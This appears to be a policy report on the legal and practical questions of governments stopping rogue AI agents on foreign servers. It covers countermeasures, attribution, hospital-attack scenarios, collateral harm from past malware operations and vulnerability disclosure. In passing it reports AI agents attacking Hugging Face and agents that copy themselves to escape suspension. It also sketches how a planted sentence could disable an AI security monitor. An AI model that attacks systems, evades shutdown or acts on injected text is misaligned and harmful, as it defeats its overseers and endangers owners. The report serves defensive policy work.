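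Asking another country for consent takes time and can reveal the operation. In 2016 Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State group's propaganda, some of which was on servers in allied countries. American officials argued over whether to tell those countries first, and eventually told some of them.

#### Sovereignty

If the host country hasn't consented, remotely entering a computer there may violate its sovereignty. The Tallinn experts agreed that an operation causing physical damage would do so, and they generally treated a loss of function the same way, but they couldn't agree about lesser interference. Governments disagree more than the experts did. They also disagree about whether a state must stop others from using its territory to cause harm, which matters when a host government does nothing.

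| Government or body | Is entering a computer abroad unlawful in itself? | Must a state stop harmful use of its territory? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No, because sovereignty is not a separate rule | Not yet a binding rule in cyberspace |
| United States | Not automatically, but it can be | Not a general binding rule |
| Germany | Only if the effects are more than negligible | Yes |
| France | It can be, even without damage | Yes |
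| African Union | Yes, however small the effect | Yes |

The United Kingdom's view is that deleting an agent from a foreign server usually breaks no international rule, while the African Union considers even logging in to the server a violation. A government that plans to act in several countries at once should assume that at least one of them will take the stricter view.

#### Intervention

States agree that they may not coerce one another over matters each is free to decide, such as its elections or economic policy. Removing a criminal's agent from a rented server would hardly coerce the host government. Sabotaging a national AI project is different, because each state may decide for itself whether to develop AI, and deterrence by sabotage is meant to make a rival give up developing it.

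#### Force and self-defence

The UN Charter forbids the use of force. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of an ordinary military operation that counts as force. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force. Burning out the chips in a data centre might well be one too, but stopping a program probably wouldn't be.

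Destroying a model's weights is harder to classify because it destroys only data. The law of war protects civilian "objects" from attack, but the experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether data counts as an object. If it doesn't, an enemy could wipe a civilian company's model without breaking the main rules on targeting.

A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack if the response is necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice reserves "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, while the United States holds that any unlawful use of force qualifies. The United States and Britain also claim a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them, but other governments reject this.

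An AI that nobody controls is neither a state nor an armed group, so claiming self-defence against it would stretch even the broader view that the right covers attacks by armed groups as well as states. Self-defence is also a weak basis for attacking a rival's unfinished model. Most governments that accept action before an attack require the attack to be imminent, and a forecast of what superintelligence might do doesn't meet that test.

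### Two excuses for breaking the rules

A government needs a legal excuse for an operation that would otherwise be unlawful. One excuse is that the operation is a legal countermeasure, meaning an act that a state may take, despite its usual obligations, to make another state stop a wrong against it. Such acts could include entering a foreign server or suspending a trade obligation.

A state can take a legal countermeasure only in response to an earlier wrong by the state it targets. The injured state must call on the other state to stop, and must normally announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it can skip the announcement if the matter is urgent. Britain goes further and says notice is not always necessary, partly because it could expose secret capabilities. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far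 as possible. It must end when the other state complies.

These limits favour pausing an agent over destroying it. Responders could suspend its programs, keep an encrypted copy of its weights and restore the server later. A proportionate response would be harder to guarantee with a hunter program, since the software chooses its own methods. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomy raises few new legal issues but increases the risk of breaking the law.

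A state can plead necessity, the second excuse, even if no other state has broken international law. Necessity allows a state to break a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, but only if there is no other way. The International Law Commission's commentary rules out the plea if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The operation also must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and a state that contributed to the danger can't use the plea. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation.

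The Tallinn experts thought a state could plead necessity even when it didn't know who was behind an attack. Germany and the Netherlands also accept the plea in cyberspace. Japanese officials have cited necessity as a basis for entering hostile servers abroad under the country's new active cyber defence law, which requires consulting the foreign minister first.

Courts rarely accept necessity, however. Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, and the International Court of Justice rejected this in 1997, partly because the environmental dangers were too uncertain. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project because it feared a future loss of control would face the same objection.

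### Who answers for an AI agent

A legal countermeasure depends on attribution, the legal judgment that an act counts as a state's own. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese lawyers, distinguishes this judgment from technically tracing an attack and publicly blaming a government, neither of which can establish that a state broke the law.

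Attribution is simple for a state's own AI systems. Article 4 of the state responsibility articles treats the conduct of an official body, such as an army, as the conduct of the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) both conclude that this applies whether a person or a machine took the step in question. Under the same rule, a government would be responsible if its own hunter program attacked the wrong computers.

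Governments often work through private hackers. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility attributes the hackers' conduct to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires effective control of the particular operation, so paying and equipping a group isn't enough. Article 8 applies to "a person or group of persons", which an AI agent is not, so the sensible approach is to treat the agent as a tool and ask who set it running and whether a state directed that person.

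This works for ARTEX, where people choose the targets, but not for an attack that nobody chose. OpenAI is a private company, so its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not an act of the United States. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* accepts that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. It adds that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks AI might eventually become so independent that holding its creator or owner responsible would be problematic.

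When an AI acts alone, no state has committed the attack, so the victim usually has no right to take legal countermeasures. The Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* overstates this problem by arguing that sovereignty, attribution and the duty to control one's territory all depend on identifiable human intent. A state can violate another's sovereignty by mistake, and it can fail to control its territory without wanting anyone to come to harm.

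AI agents also make it harder to trace an attack to the people responsible. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) points out that one person can run thousands of agents and that automated systems can produce false clues. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

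A victim with no attacker to blame may still have a complaint against the country where the agent is running. Many states accept a duty, known as due diligence, to take reasonable steps when they know that somebody is using their territory to seriously harm another state.

The leading case began in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the remaining mines from Albanian waters without permission, even though Albania had failed in its duty to warn.

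An AI agent of unknown origin closely resembles the mines in the Corfu Channel case. A host state that knows about the agent and does nothing may be breaking the law, but that doesn't automatically entitle the victim to go in and remove it.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought the duty didn't require a state to monitor its networks for threats in advance. A host that doesn't know about the agent has therefore done nothing wrong, so the victim should send it a clear warning with the servers' addresses. The host only has to make a reasonable effort to stop the agent. If its few investigators try and fail, it hasn't breached the duty, and the victim has to rely on necessity to justify acting.

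Just Security says states arguably have a broader duty to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents in the first place. Such a duty could make a government answerable for lax rules on AI testing.

### An attack on hospitals

Suppose an AI agent locks the patient records of a dozen British hospitals on a Friday night and keeps breaking into more. Nobody knows who started it. The agent runs on two rented servers, one in France and one in the fictional country of Ruritania. Each server holds a full copy of the model's weights and can run the agent without the other.

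British ministers can authorise the National Cyber Force to act, but its lawyers should first ask both host countries, France and Ruritania, for help. France belongs to the Budapest Convention, whose members keep contact points open 24 hours a day. If the French authorities agree, they can have the hosting company copy the server's disk as evidence and switch the machine off, so no British official needs to access it. Ruritania doesn't reply to the request for help.

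The force could break into the Ruritanian server and suspend the agent. Under Britain's published position, this probably wouldn't break any rule of international law. Ruritania may disagree, as many other governments would, so Britain needs a legal excuse in case its position is wrong. The operation wouldn't coerce the Ruritanian government, and stopping a program on one server wouldn't count as a use of force. The rules on coercion and the use of force would matter only if the server also ran something important, such as a Ruritanian power station.

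Self-defence is a weak legal justification in this case because Britain can't name an attacker. It would also be difficult to establish how many deaths, if any, the attack caused. After ransomware disrupted blood testing for London hospitals in 2024, an investigation found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) explains that the connection between an act and the resulting harm must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

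A legal countermeasure looks more promising once Ruritania has ignored the warning. France or Germany could argue that Ruritania had breached its duty to act and that entering the server was a proportionate response. Britain would have trouble making that argument because it doesn't accept that the duty is binding in cyberspace, and Ruritania could cite that position in reply. Britain's narrow reading of the law gives its own hackers more freedom, but it also means Britain can call less of other states' conduct unlawful.

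The remaining justification is necessity. Patients' lives are plainly an essential interest, and the peril is immediate. The condition that is harder to meet is that Britain must have no other way to protect them. Hospitals could block traffic from the two known servers, disconnect their networks or restore their records from backups. If blocking works, the plea of necessity fails. If the agent keeps switching to new addresses and disconnecting the hospitals would itself endanger patients, Britain has a reasonable case. That case would be much weaker if the agent had escaped from a British government test.

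The force should do no more than the emergency requires. It should suspend the agent without wiping the server, leave other customers' programs alone, record every command, and tell Ruritania what it has done. It should also act at the same time as the French, because an agent that detects that one server has stopped responding may copy itself elsewhere from the other.

#### If Ruritania's government is behind it

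If British intelligence found that Ruritania's military intelligence service had started the agent and given it a list of hospitals, the attack would be Ruritania's own act under Article 4. Ruritania could not defend itself by showing that the agent had planned the attack or added other hospitals, because a state is responsible for its official bodies even when they exceed their instructions. If the service had used a private contractor, Britain would have to show that the service directed or controlled the operation, and responsibility for the extra hospitals would be less certain.

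Britain would no longer need to rely on a state's disputed duty to control its territory. Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that a state's covert cyber operation could breach the ban on intervention if it coercively disrupted essential medical services. Britain could demand that Ruritania stop and, given the urgency, enter the server immediately as a legal countermeasure. It could also disable other computers that the intelligence service used, as long as the total effect stayed proportionate and Britain stopped when Ruritania did.

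A lawful countermeasure against Ruritania excuses Britain's conduct only toward Ruritania. If France had refused to help, the countermeasure would not justify breaking into the French server, and Britain would still need France's consent or a separate plea of necessity.

If many patients had died, Britain might also claim self-defence and use force against the unit running the attack. It would have to report this to the UN Security Council, and it would need much better evidence that the attack had caused the deaths than it would need to justify suspending a program.

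If the intelligence was wrong and Ruritania was innocent, Britain's operation would itself be unlawful unless necessity excused it. Britain would also face little pressure to disclose its evidence at home. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can meet every standard of legal attribution internally without disclosing any proof domestically.

Reliable attribution may also come too late to help the hospitals. The WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, and the British and American governments did not formally blame North Korea until December. On the first night, Britain would probably have to rely on French consent and a narrow plea of necessity. Legal countermeasures would become useful later, if Ruritania kept starting new agents after Britain had stopped the first.

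## Harm to bystanders and the leaking of government tools

A lawful operation can still hurt people who have nothing to do with the attack. The Ruritanian server might also run a dental clinic's bookings, and the tool that suspended the agent might later reach criminals. Both kinds of accident have already happened with ordinary malware, at a cost of billions of dollars.

### Microsoft and the No-IP domains

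Internet providers often change the numerical address of a home connection, which makes it hard to reach a small server or security camera there. The American company No-IP gives customers a fixed name that points to their current address. The service was also useful to criminals, because infected computers could find the criminals' server by name even after its address changed.

In June 2014 Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that two families of malware were using more than 18,400 of these names. Without hearing from No-IP, the judge gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 domains that carried essentially all of the company's free service. Microsoft was supposed to block the listed names and pass on everyone else's traffic. No-IP's chief executive first heard of the case at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone brought the order to his home, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

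Microsoft's servers couldn't handle No-IP's traffic, which normally ran to billions of lookups a day. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports that the disruption affected nearly 5 million names and the websites and devices of 1.8 million customers. One customer complained that the seizure had affected the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother. No-IP told Krebs that only a little over 2,000 of the listed names were still active, so more than 2,000 names stopped working for each one that criminals might still have been using. Microsoft returned the domains within three days, but Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that the last users took nearly a week to get back online.

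Microsoft blamed the malware for more than 7.4 million infections and said that No-IP had consistently failed to prevent abuse. But Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told Krebs that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and police. A phone call might have achieved most of what the seizure did, though it could have alerted the criminals.

AI services share infrastructure in much the same way. The Russian malware LameHug got its commands from a model on Hugging Face. A government could have disabled it by blocking Hugging Face's address, but that would also have cut off everyone else who relied on the site.

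### NotPetya's victims outside Ukraine

A domain seizure affects only the users of those domains, but software that spreads by itself can move beyond its intended targets. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data, through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It then spread between computers using EternalBlue, a break-in tool leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Mimikatz, which collects passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but the stolen passwords let NotPetya into patched machines too, according to Smarter MSP.

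The security company ESET estimated that 80% of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The damage elsewhere was still large. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers. Estimates of the worldwide cost reach $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley health system lost its systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists two hospitals and 78 other sites in that health system.

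Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that NotPetya had infected Russian computers too. If the American charges are right, its creators couldn't keep it out of their own country. They meant to cause destruction, so a government trying to stop an AI agent should do much less damage. But a hunter program would need a target check at least as reliable as the one that kept Stuxnet mostly harmless outside Natanz, and it would travel through the same company networks that carried NotPetya out of Ukraine.

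### Crashed machines and missing services

EternalBlue tended to crash the computers it broke into, and NSA staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen" after the blue screen Windows displays when it fails. In its early years, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. A spy whose tool crashes a computer may lose access to it, but a government that crashes a hijacked hospital server while trying to clean it may leave doctors without records. Even a correct repair can do damage if it is delivered badly, as when Welchia overloaded the US Navy's network.

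Shutting down a healthy service can also hurt people. When the WannaCry ransomware reached English hospitals in May 2017, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Only 34 reported computers locked by WannaCry. The other 46 reported disruption without an infection, although a few turned out to have infected devices. Some had switched off email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and staff went back to pen and paper.

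These figures come from *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Health officials estimated that the attack led to 19,494 cancelled appointments, but nobody knows how many were due to precautionary shutdowns. Turning off email also made it harder for national officials to reach the hospitals. If hospitals come to rely on an AI model for records or scans, an order to switch it off could cause similar trouble. Defenders already experienced some of this trouble when they lost Anthropic's Mythos overnight in June 2026.

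The measure that stopped WannaCry did not harm bystanders. Before locking a computer, the program tried to contact a specific web domain, and it stopped if it got an answer. On the first evening of the outbreak, a security researcher activated this "kill switch" by registering the domain, without having to enter anyone's computer. Machines that WannaCry had already locked stayed locked. The kill switch was a lucky find, and an AI agent is unlikely to have one unless its builder includes it.

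### From the NSA to WannaCry

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows that let an outsider take over a computer across a network. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. Former employees called the intelligence it produced "unreal" and recalled discussions about whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. One feared that a target would notice the tool and turn it on the United States, leaving the entire Defense Department vulnerable.

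In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. How it got them is still unclear. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue itself on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

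The NSA's warning therefore gave computer owners about two months to protect themselves. Every NHS organisation infected with WannaCry was running Windows without Microsoft's patch or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. NHS Digital had sent out alerts in March and April but couldn't force anyone to act on them. An earlier warning would have given owners years, and many more of them would probably have installed the patch. The Shadow Brokers made matters much worse by publishing a finished tool, since building one from a description of the flaw takes time and skill.

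Tools also escape through sales. Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, contains 23 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users in 2025:

- in February, a customer of a company that sells surveillance software
- in the summer, suspected Russian spies, who planted it on Ukrainian websites
- by the end of the year, criminals in China, who used it to steal cryptocurrency

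The security firm iVerify counted at least 42,000 devices affected by Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, and found some evidence that it began as an American government tool, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. Two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris later said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

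A government that buys its tools has to trust the supplier's staff as well as its own. In February 2026 a U.S. court sentenced Peter Williams, a former L3Harris executive, to 87 months in prison for stealing eight exploit components meant only for the United States and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker. The price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Some people suspect that Coruna leaked through this sale, but nobody has proved it.

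### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day. In the United States, a group of agencies decides whether to report each one or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure in the original 2010 charter of this Vulnerabilities Equities Process:

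1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to a central office and recommends reporting or keeping it.
2. Within one business day, the office alerts the other agencies, including the CIA, Cyber Command and the Department of Homeland Security. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, their representatives vote.
4. If they decide to report the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. If they keep it, they reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

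The agencies can also restrict how the government uses a flaw or warn only selected organisations. But flaws bought under a confidentiality agreement, or received from some foreign partners, don't go through the review. Since 2017 the charter has favoured disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. Most of the process is policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

Outsiders can't tell how well the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. It doesn't give the number still secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws vendors fixed. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws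 they review. Even if that is true, it is only mildly reassuring, because a single undisclosed flaw can do widespread damage, as the one behind EternalBlue did.

Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Much of the disagreement is about how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If nobody else does, secrecy does the public little harm until the tool leaks. A 2017 RAND study of one collection of zero-days found that they generally lasted seven years or more before the software's maker learned of them or happened to remove them.

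AI has probably made that figure out of date. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about reporting security flaws, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in testing, and that more than 99% were still unrepaired when the company announced the model. If one company's model can find a flaw, another's probably can too, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But AI may also find flaws faster than software makers can repair them. Anthropic initially gave the model only to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software. The US government is planning a clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers, according to a later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

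### If a tool for disabling AI leaked

A sentence that reliably stops a popular model would be harder to keep secret than EternalBlue, because the government has to send it to every agent it wants to stop, and the agent's operator can read it in the logs. An attacker who learned the sentence could hide it in the network traffic that a bank's AI security monitor reads, then break in while the monitor is down. Emailing the sentence to a hospital's AI assistant could stop that too.

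Leaks of other tools would have different effects. A thief who learned of a flaw in the software that data centres use to run models might be able to crash many models at once, but the software's maker could fix the flaw, as Microsoft did with Windows. A thief who stole the passwords to an AI company's shutdown controls could cut off all its customers from its model until staff regained control and changed the passwords.

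If the government finds a flaw in a model that a company hosts, it should tell the company privately. The company can then protect all its customers at once, and the government loses little because it can still ask the company to close a criminal's account.

Open-weight models are more difficult, because a fix won't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing the sentence would help honest users filter it out, but criminals would filter it out too. Keeping it secret lets it work against criminals for a while but leaves honest users exposed if it leaks. A reasonable compromise would be to warn the developer, large hosting companies and critical services first, then publish on a fixed date. The date should be fixed because an agency that finds a tool useful may keep postponing disclosure, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

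### When half the alarms are false

Even a well-guarded tool does harm if someone points it at the wrong computers. Suppose investigators scan 10 million machines, of which 10,000 host a hostile agent. Their detector finds 99% of those machines and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

correct alarms = 10,000 × 99% = 9,900

false alarms = 9,990,000 × 0.1% = 9,990

About half of the 19,890 flagged machines are therefore clean. The detector rarely flags a clean machine, but there are 999 clean machines for each one that hosts the agent, so the mistakes add up.

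A second check can remove nearly all the false alarms if it is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to flag a clean machine that the first check wrongly flagged than any other clean machine. With the same error rates, it would confirm 9,801 of the hostile machines and only about 10 of the clean ones. However, the two checks together would miss 199 hostile machines, compared with 100 for the first check alone.

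| Machines hosting the agent | Checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Innocent share of machines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 10,000 | Two, independent | 9,801 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Two, with a shared weakness | 9,801 | 5,000 | 34% |
| 100 | One | 99 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 100 | Two, independent | 98 | 10 | 9% |

In the third row, half of the machines that the first check wrongly flags run a legitimate copy of the agent's open-weight model, and both checks flag that model as the agent. The second check therefore protects none of those 4,995 owners. A better pair of checks would look for different things, such as the agent's software and a victim's records of an attack from the same machine. This would also help to distinguish criminals' ARTEX panels from security testers'.

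The last two rows are the most awkward for a government because an outbreak is easiest to stop while only 100 machines host the agent. At that stage, however, almost every machine that a single check flags is a false positive. Requiring two independent checks reduces the flagged machines to about 108, few enough for officials to contact the hosting companies before doing anything drastic.

### Precautions before an operation

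Some operations have been much more careful than the No-IP seizure. In 2026 the FBI sent commands to home and office routers that Russian military hackers had altered to misdirect their owners' traffic. The commands collected evidence, restored the proper settings and closed the hackers' way in. The FBI first tested them on the affected TP-Link hardware and its built-in software. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the routers kept working normally and that the FBI didn't collect the content of anyone's communications. Owners could undo the changes by resetting the router, as iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* explains.

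Those assurances come from the department itself, and an owner whose router failed might not have known whom to blame. Still, testing makes sense for routers because every unit of a given model works in much the same way. AI agents are less predictable. Officials could test a suspend command on the software that runs an agent, ideally with help from the software's maker and the hosting company, but a test can't cover everything the agent might do when it notices the attempt. They should therefore use a method that stops all the agent's programs at once.

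#### Acting narrowly

In its 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange servers, the FBI identified each hostile file by its exact location on the server and deleted only those files. It was less certain that the servers were in the United States. Techdirt's *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers* quotes the warrant application, which called them "presumptively" American based on public registration records and estimated locations.

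A list of specific machines is just as useful against AI agents, but a file's location is an unreliable way to identify an agent, because the agent can move or rename its files. An agent's weights may also be identical to those an honest user downloaded, which is another reason to suspend the agent rather than delete it.

#### Expiry dates and ways back

Software authorised by a court order may keep running after the order expires. The FBI asked for 14 days to free computers from Qakbot, and a program that stays on people's machines after such a deadline needs its own stop date. Expiry dates also suit measures against AI agents well. A network block or planted text could lapse after a day unless an official renews it, which limits the harm if everyone forgets about it. The expiry date should depend on a clock that the agent can't change.

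Reversibility matters even more when false alarms are likely. An owner can get a wrongly suspended program back within minutes but needs a backup to recover a deleted one. Burning out chips cannot be reversed, and neither can poisoning a model that other people may copy.

#### Notice and compensation

No-IP's experience is a good reason to contact the service provider before acting, unless the provider is helping the criminals. When the target is an AI agent, officials should do this by phone or in person, since the agent may be reading the provider's email. Officials can usually notify the owners of individual machines afterwards, in a message that explains what they changed and how to reverse it.

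Compensation is the weakest of these precautions in practice. Microsoft and No-IP settled, but their joint announcement did little for the 1.8 million customers, several of whom asked in the comments on No-IP's post who would pay for their losses. American federal courts normally require a company that obtains a temporary restraining order to put up money in case the order was wrong. That money protects the other party to the case, not its customers, and the federal government doesn't have to put up any. A government that expects even ten false alarms could promise in advance to cover repair costs and lost income for the owners of wrongly targeted systems. Keeping that promise would be cheap after a narrow operation and extremely expensive after a shutdown of the internet, roughly in proportion to the harm done.

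### Retaliation and mistaken identity

Testing can show what a tool does to a computer, but not how another government will respond. In February 2018, after blaming Russia for NotPetya, Britain and the United States both vaguely threatened to retaliate, according to Fortune (2018). A state that loses a data centre to sabotage might do more than threaten, and it might choose easier targets, such as the attacker's hospitals or power companies. The people harmed would have had no say in the original operation. Officials can lower the risk of retaliation by keeping the operation's effects small and having a private channel to the other government, but they can't measure the remaining risk in a laboratory.

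Officials may also find the right machine and blame the wrong person. Coruna had three sets of users in a year, probably none of whom had written it, so a victim who recognised the code would still not have known who was attacking. Recognising an agent built on a public model with free software would not identify the attacker either. If a machine has been hijacked, officials might blame its owner, who is another victim. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government that struck back before OpenAI recognised its own agents would have been guessing who was responsible. If it had only suspended programs, it could have restarted them after discovering a mistake.

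## Who pays for these measures, who carries them out and who checks them

A government needs software built in advance, and staff who have practised using it, to suspend an agent's programs within minutes and restart them after a mistake. Governments spend heavily on related work, such as hacking foreign networks and testing AI models for weaknesses, but none appears to have a public programme dedicated to disabling malicious AI systems.

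### What governments spend now

Most of the money pays for ordinary military cyber work. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations and $633 million for cyber research, according to MeriTalk. A further $12.1 billion would mostly protect the Pentagon's own systems and weapons. The $7.7 billion covers teams that defend networks as well as teams that attack them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* notes that the Pentagon's cyber totals include classified programmes, so they could include a secret project against AI systems.

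Cyber Command's AI budget is much smaller but growing fast. It requested $5 million for 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The money would buy AI to help its staff sort intelligence, choose targets, plan attacks and analyse malware, rather than tools for hacking AI systems. The command expects the figure to fall to $47 million by 2030. That decline makes sense if it is mainly buying tools once, but would be harder to explain if it had to keep up with attackers who can switch models quickly.

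The AI security work that research agencies fund is mostly meant to protect models from attack or make them safer. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect hidden backdoors in trained models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs SABER, which attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, and the British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. Some of this work could be used against a hostile system, since a team that knows how to fool an American drone would find it easier to fool a Chinese one.

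The closest public precedent for a programme against rogue AI agents is HACCS, which DARPA started in 2017. It aimed to build software that would find botnets, enter the hijacked devices through known flaws and remove the malware without disturbing the devices. The hunter program that RAND's Vermeer described is roughly the same idea, but it targets an AI agent instead of malware. Both raise the question of how much freedom to give the software.

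The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026, is a committee of senior officials, though its name suggests a unit for fighting AI. It coordinates federal AI policy and must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Five ways to pay for the work

| Way of paying | Speed | Secrecy | Risk of leaks |
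|---|---|---|---|
| An agency's own team | Slow to build, quick to use | High | One theft can expose the whole collection |
| Research grants | Years | Low, because researchers publish | Publishing an attack method gives it to everyone |
| Prizes | A year or two, with a fixed end date | Low | Every competing team has a working tool |
| Contracts with AI companies | Days or weeks once a contract exists | Medium | The supplier's staff and systems become targets |
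| Standby agreements with cloud providers | Minutes or hours once signed | Medium | Little to steal apart from the passwords for issuing orders |

An agency's own team makes most sense for tools that enter other people's computers, because the agency can control who sees them. That control can fail, as it did when the NSA's EternalBlue exploit leaked. Mondaq's *Declassified* reports that the FBI's first public cyber strategy, released in September 2026, includes an in-house programme for court-authorised remote disruption tools.

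Prizes work well when judges can score the result and publication does no harm. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final round, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won the top prize of $4 million. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as free software.

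Free release suits repair tools, but it would be a serious problem for a tool that shuts agents down, because criminals would study it first. A better prize would reward detectors that tell hostile agents from honest ones. Judges could count how many hostile agents each detector missed and how many honest ones it flagged, and the winning detector would reduce the false alarms that make early action risky.

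Grants suit questions that nobody can yet answer, such as how to keep control of a hunter program that chooses its own methods. Standby agreements are more practical. A cloud provider and a government would agree beforehand who may issue an order, how staff check that it is genuine, what they suspend and who pays if the order is wrong. They could then rehearse the procedure. This would probably be the cheapest of the five options and needs no new hacking tools. However, it covers only machines whose owners have signed an agreement.

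### When the supplier also runs the target

Companies own the strongest AI models, so a government that wants to use one to track a rogue AI will usually have to rent it. The supplier may be the same company that lost control of the rogue AI. If OpenAI's agents had spread beyond Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the best tools for tracking them might have been another OpenAI model, run by a company with money and reputation at stake. Models from the same developer may also share weaknesses, which the rogue agents could exploit in the model tracking them.

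In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to monitor their models, prevent them from hacking and accept outside evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as a one-page set of voluntary commitments, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord gives the government no way to make its own checks during an attack.

The Pentagon wants some computing capacity of its own and requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. All of this money depends on a special budget bill, and none is in the ordinary request. Owning the machines also doesn't give the military a leading model to run on them. A cheaper precaution is to hold contracts with two rival developers and keep a tested open-weight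 model on government computers. Officials would then have a fallback ready before an emergency, whereas Hugging Face's staff had to find one during theirs.

### What the March 2026 strategy promised

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) says the administration will "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. According to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026), Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, soon added that he meant companies sharing information and tools so that the government could respond, not running offensive campaigns.

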